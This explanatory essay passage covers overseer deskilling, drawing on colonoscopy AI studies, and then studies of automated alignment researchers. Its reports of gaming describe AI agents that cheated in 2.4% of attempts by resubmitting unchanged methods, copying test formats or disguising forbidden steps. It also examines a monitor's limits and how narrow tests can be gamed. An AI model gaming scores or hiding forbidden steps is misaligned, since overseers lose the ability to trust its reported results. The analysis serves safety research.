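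Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
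| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but the difference almost vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. Three of those seven doctors did no more than 25 procedures in the last phase. Experienced doctors showed no clear loss, though the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%.

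Two other sources give more reason for optimism. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had used AI in their first training later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a separate study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring. Together, these studies don't establish that assistance makes people worse or that it teaches them much.

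An overseer does similar work, because she also searches long, uneventful records for rare problems while an assistant points out suspicious places. She too could lose the habit of searching for herself. But unlike growths in the bowel, an agent trained on her labels does more of what she misses, so an overseer whose skill stays the same can fall behind. She may also never find out that a label was wrong, whereas doctors can learn from laboratory tests on the growths they remove.

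On the other hand, a critique that gives reasons may teach an overseer more than a mark on a screen. Practice can also improve her judgement, as it did for Jain and colleagues' labellers. An organisation can track each overseer's skill by regularly testing her without her helpers. If her score falls while the team's score rises, she is becoming less able to check the helpers' work.

### Automated researchers

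Models can already do much of the training work when people give them a reliable test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, following instructions hidden in documents, and revealing private information. The study follows Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which Claude models looked for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones.

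For each kind of behaviour, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and kept another hidden. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The copies could not use test data or have a stronger model write the training examples. The scoring program disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

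A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would therefore score 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 68%. Developers who train on several kinds of violation could use the same rule so that high scores on the easy kinds don't make up for failure on another.

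The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising their own methods for seven of the behaviours. The automated researchers beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each automated result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

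In an experiment resembling one round of bootstrapping, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores, so the 65% may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in general. The experiment also covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether errors would build up over many rounds.

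A monitor found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but some agents copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor and the researchers were both Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's cheating still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

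Anthropic also acknowledges that the ten behaviours were narrow, that the methods may have damaged skills nobody measured, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those because each test takes so long. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

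People still decided which behaviours were unacceptable and how to measure them. If the firm had a reliable test for open links, automated researchers could try a hundred ways of training the office agent to stop creating them. But if the test covered only links made through the sharing menu, the researchers could get a perfect score while the agent kept making open links with typed commands.
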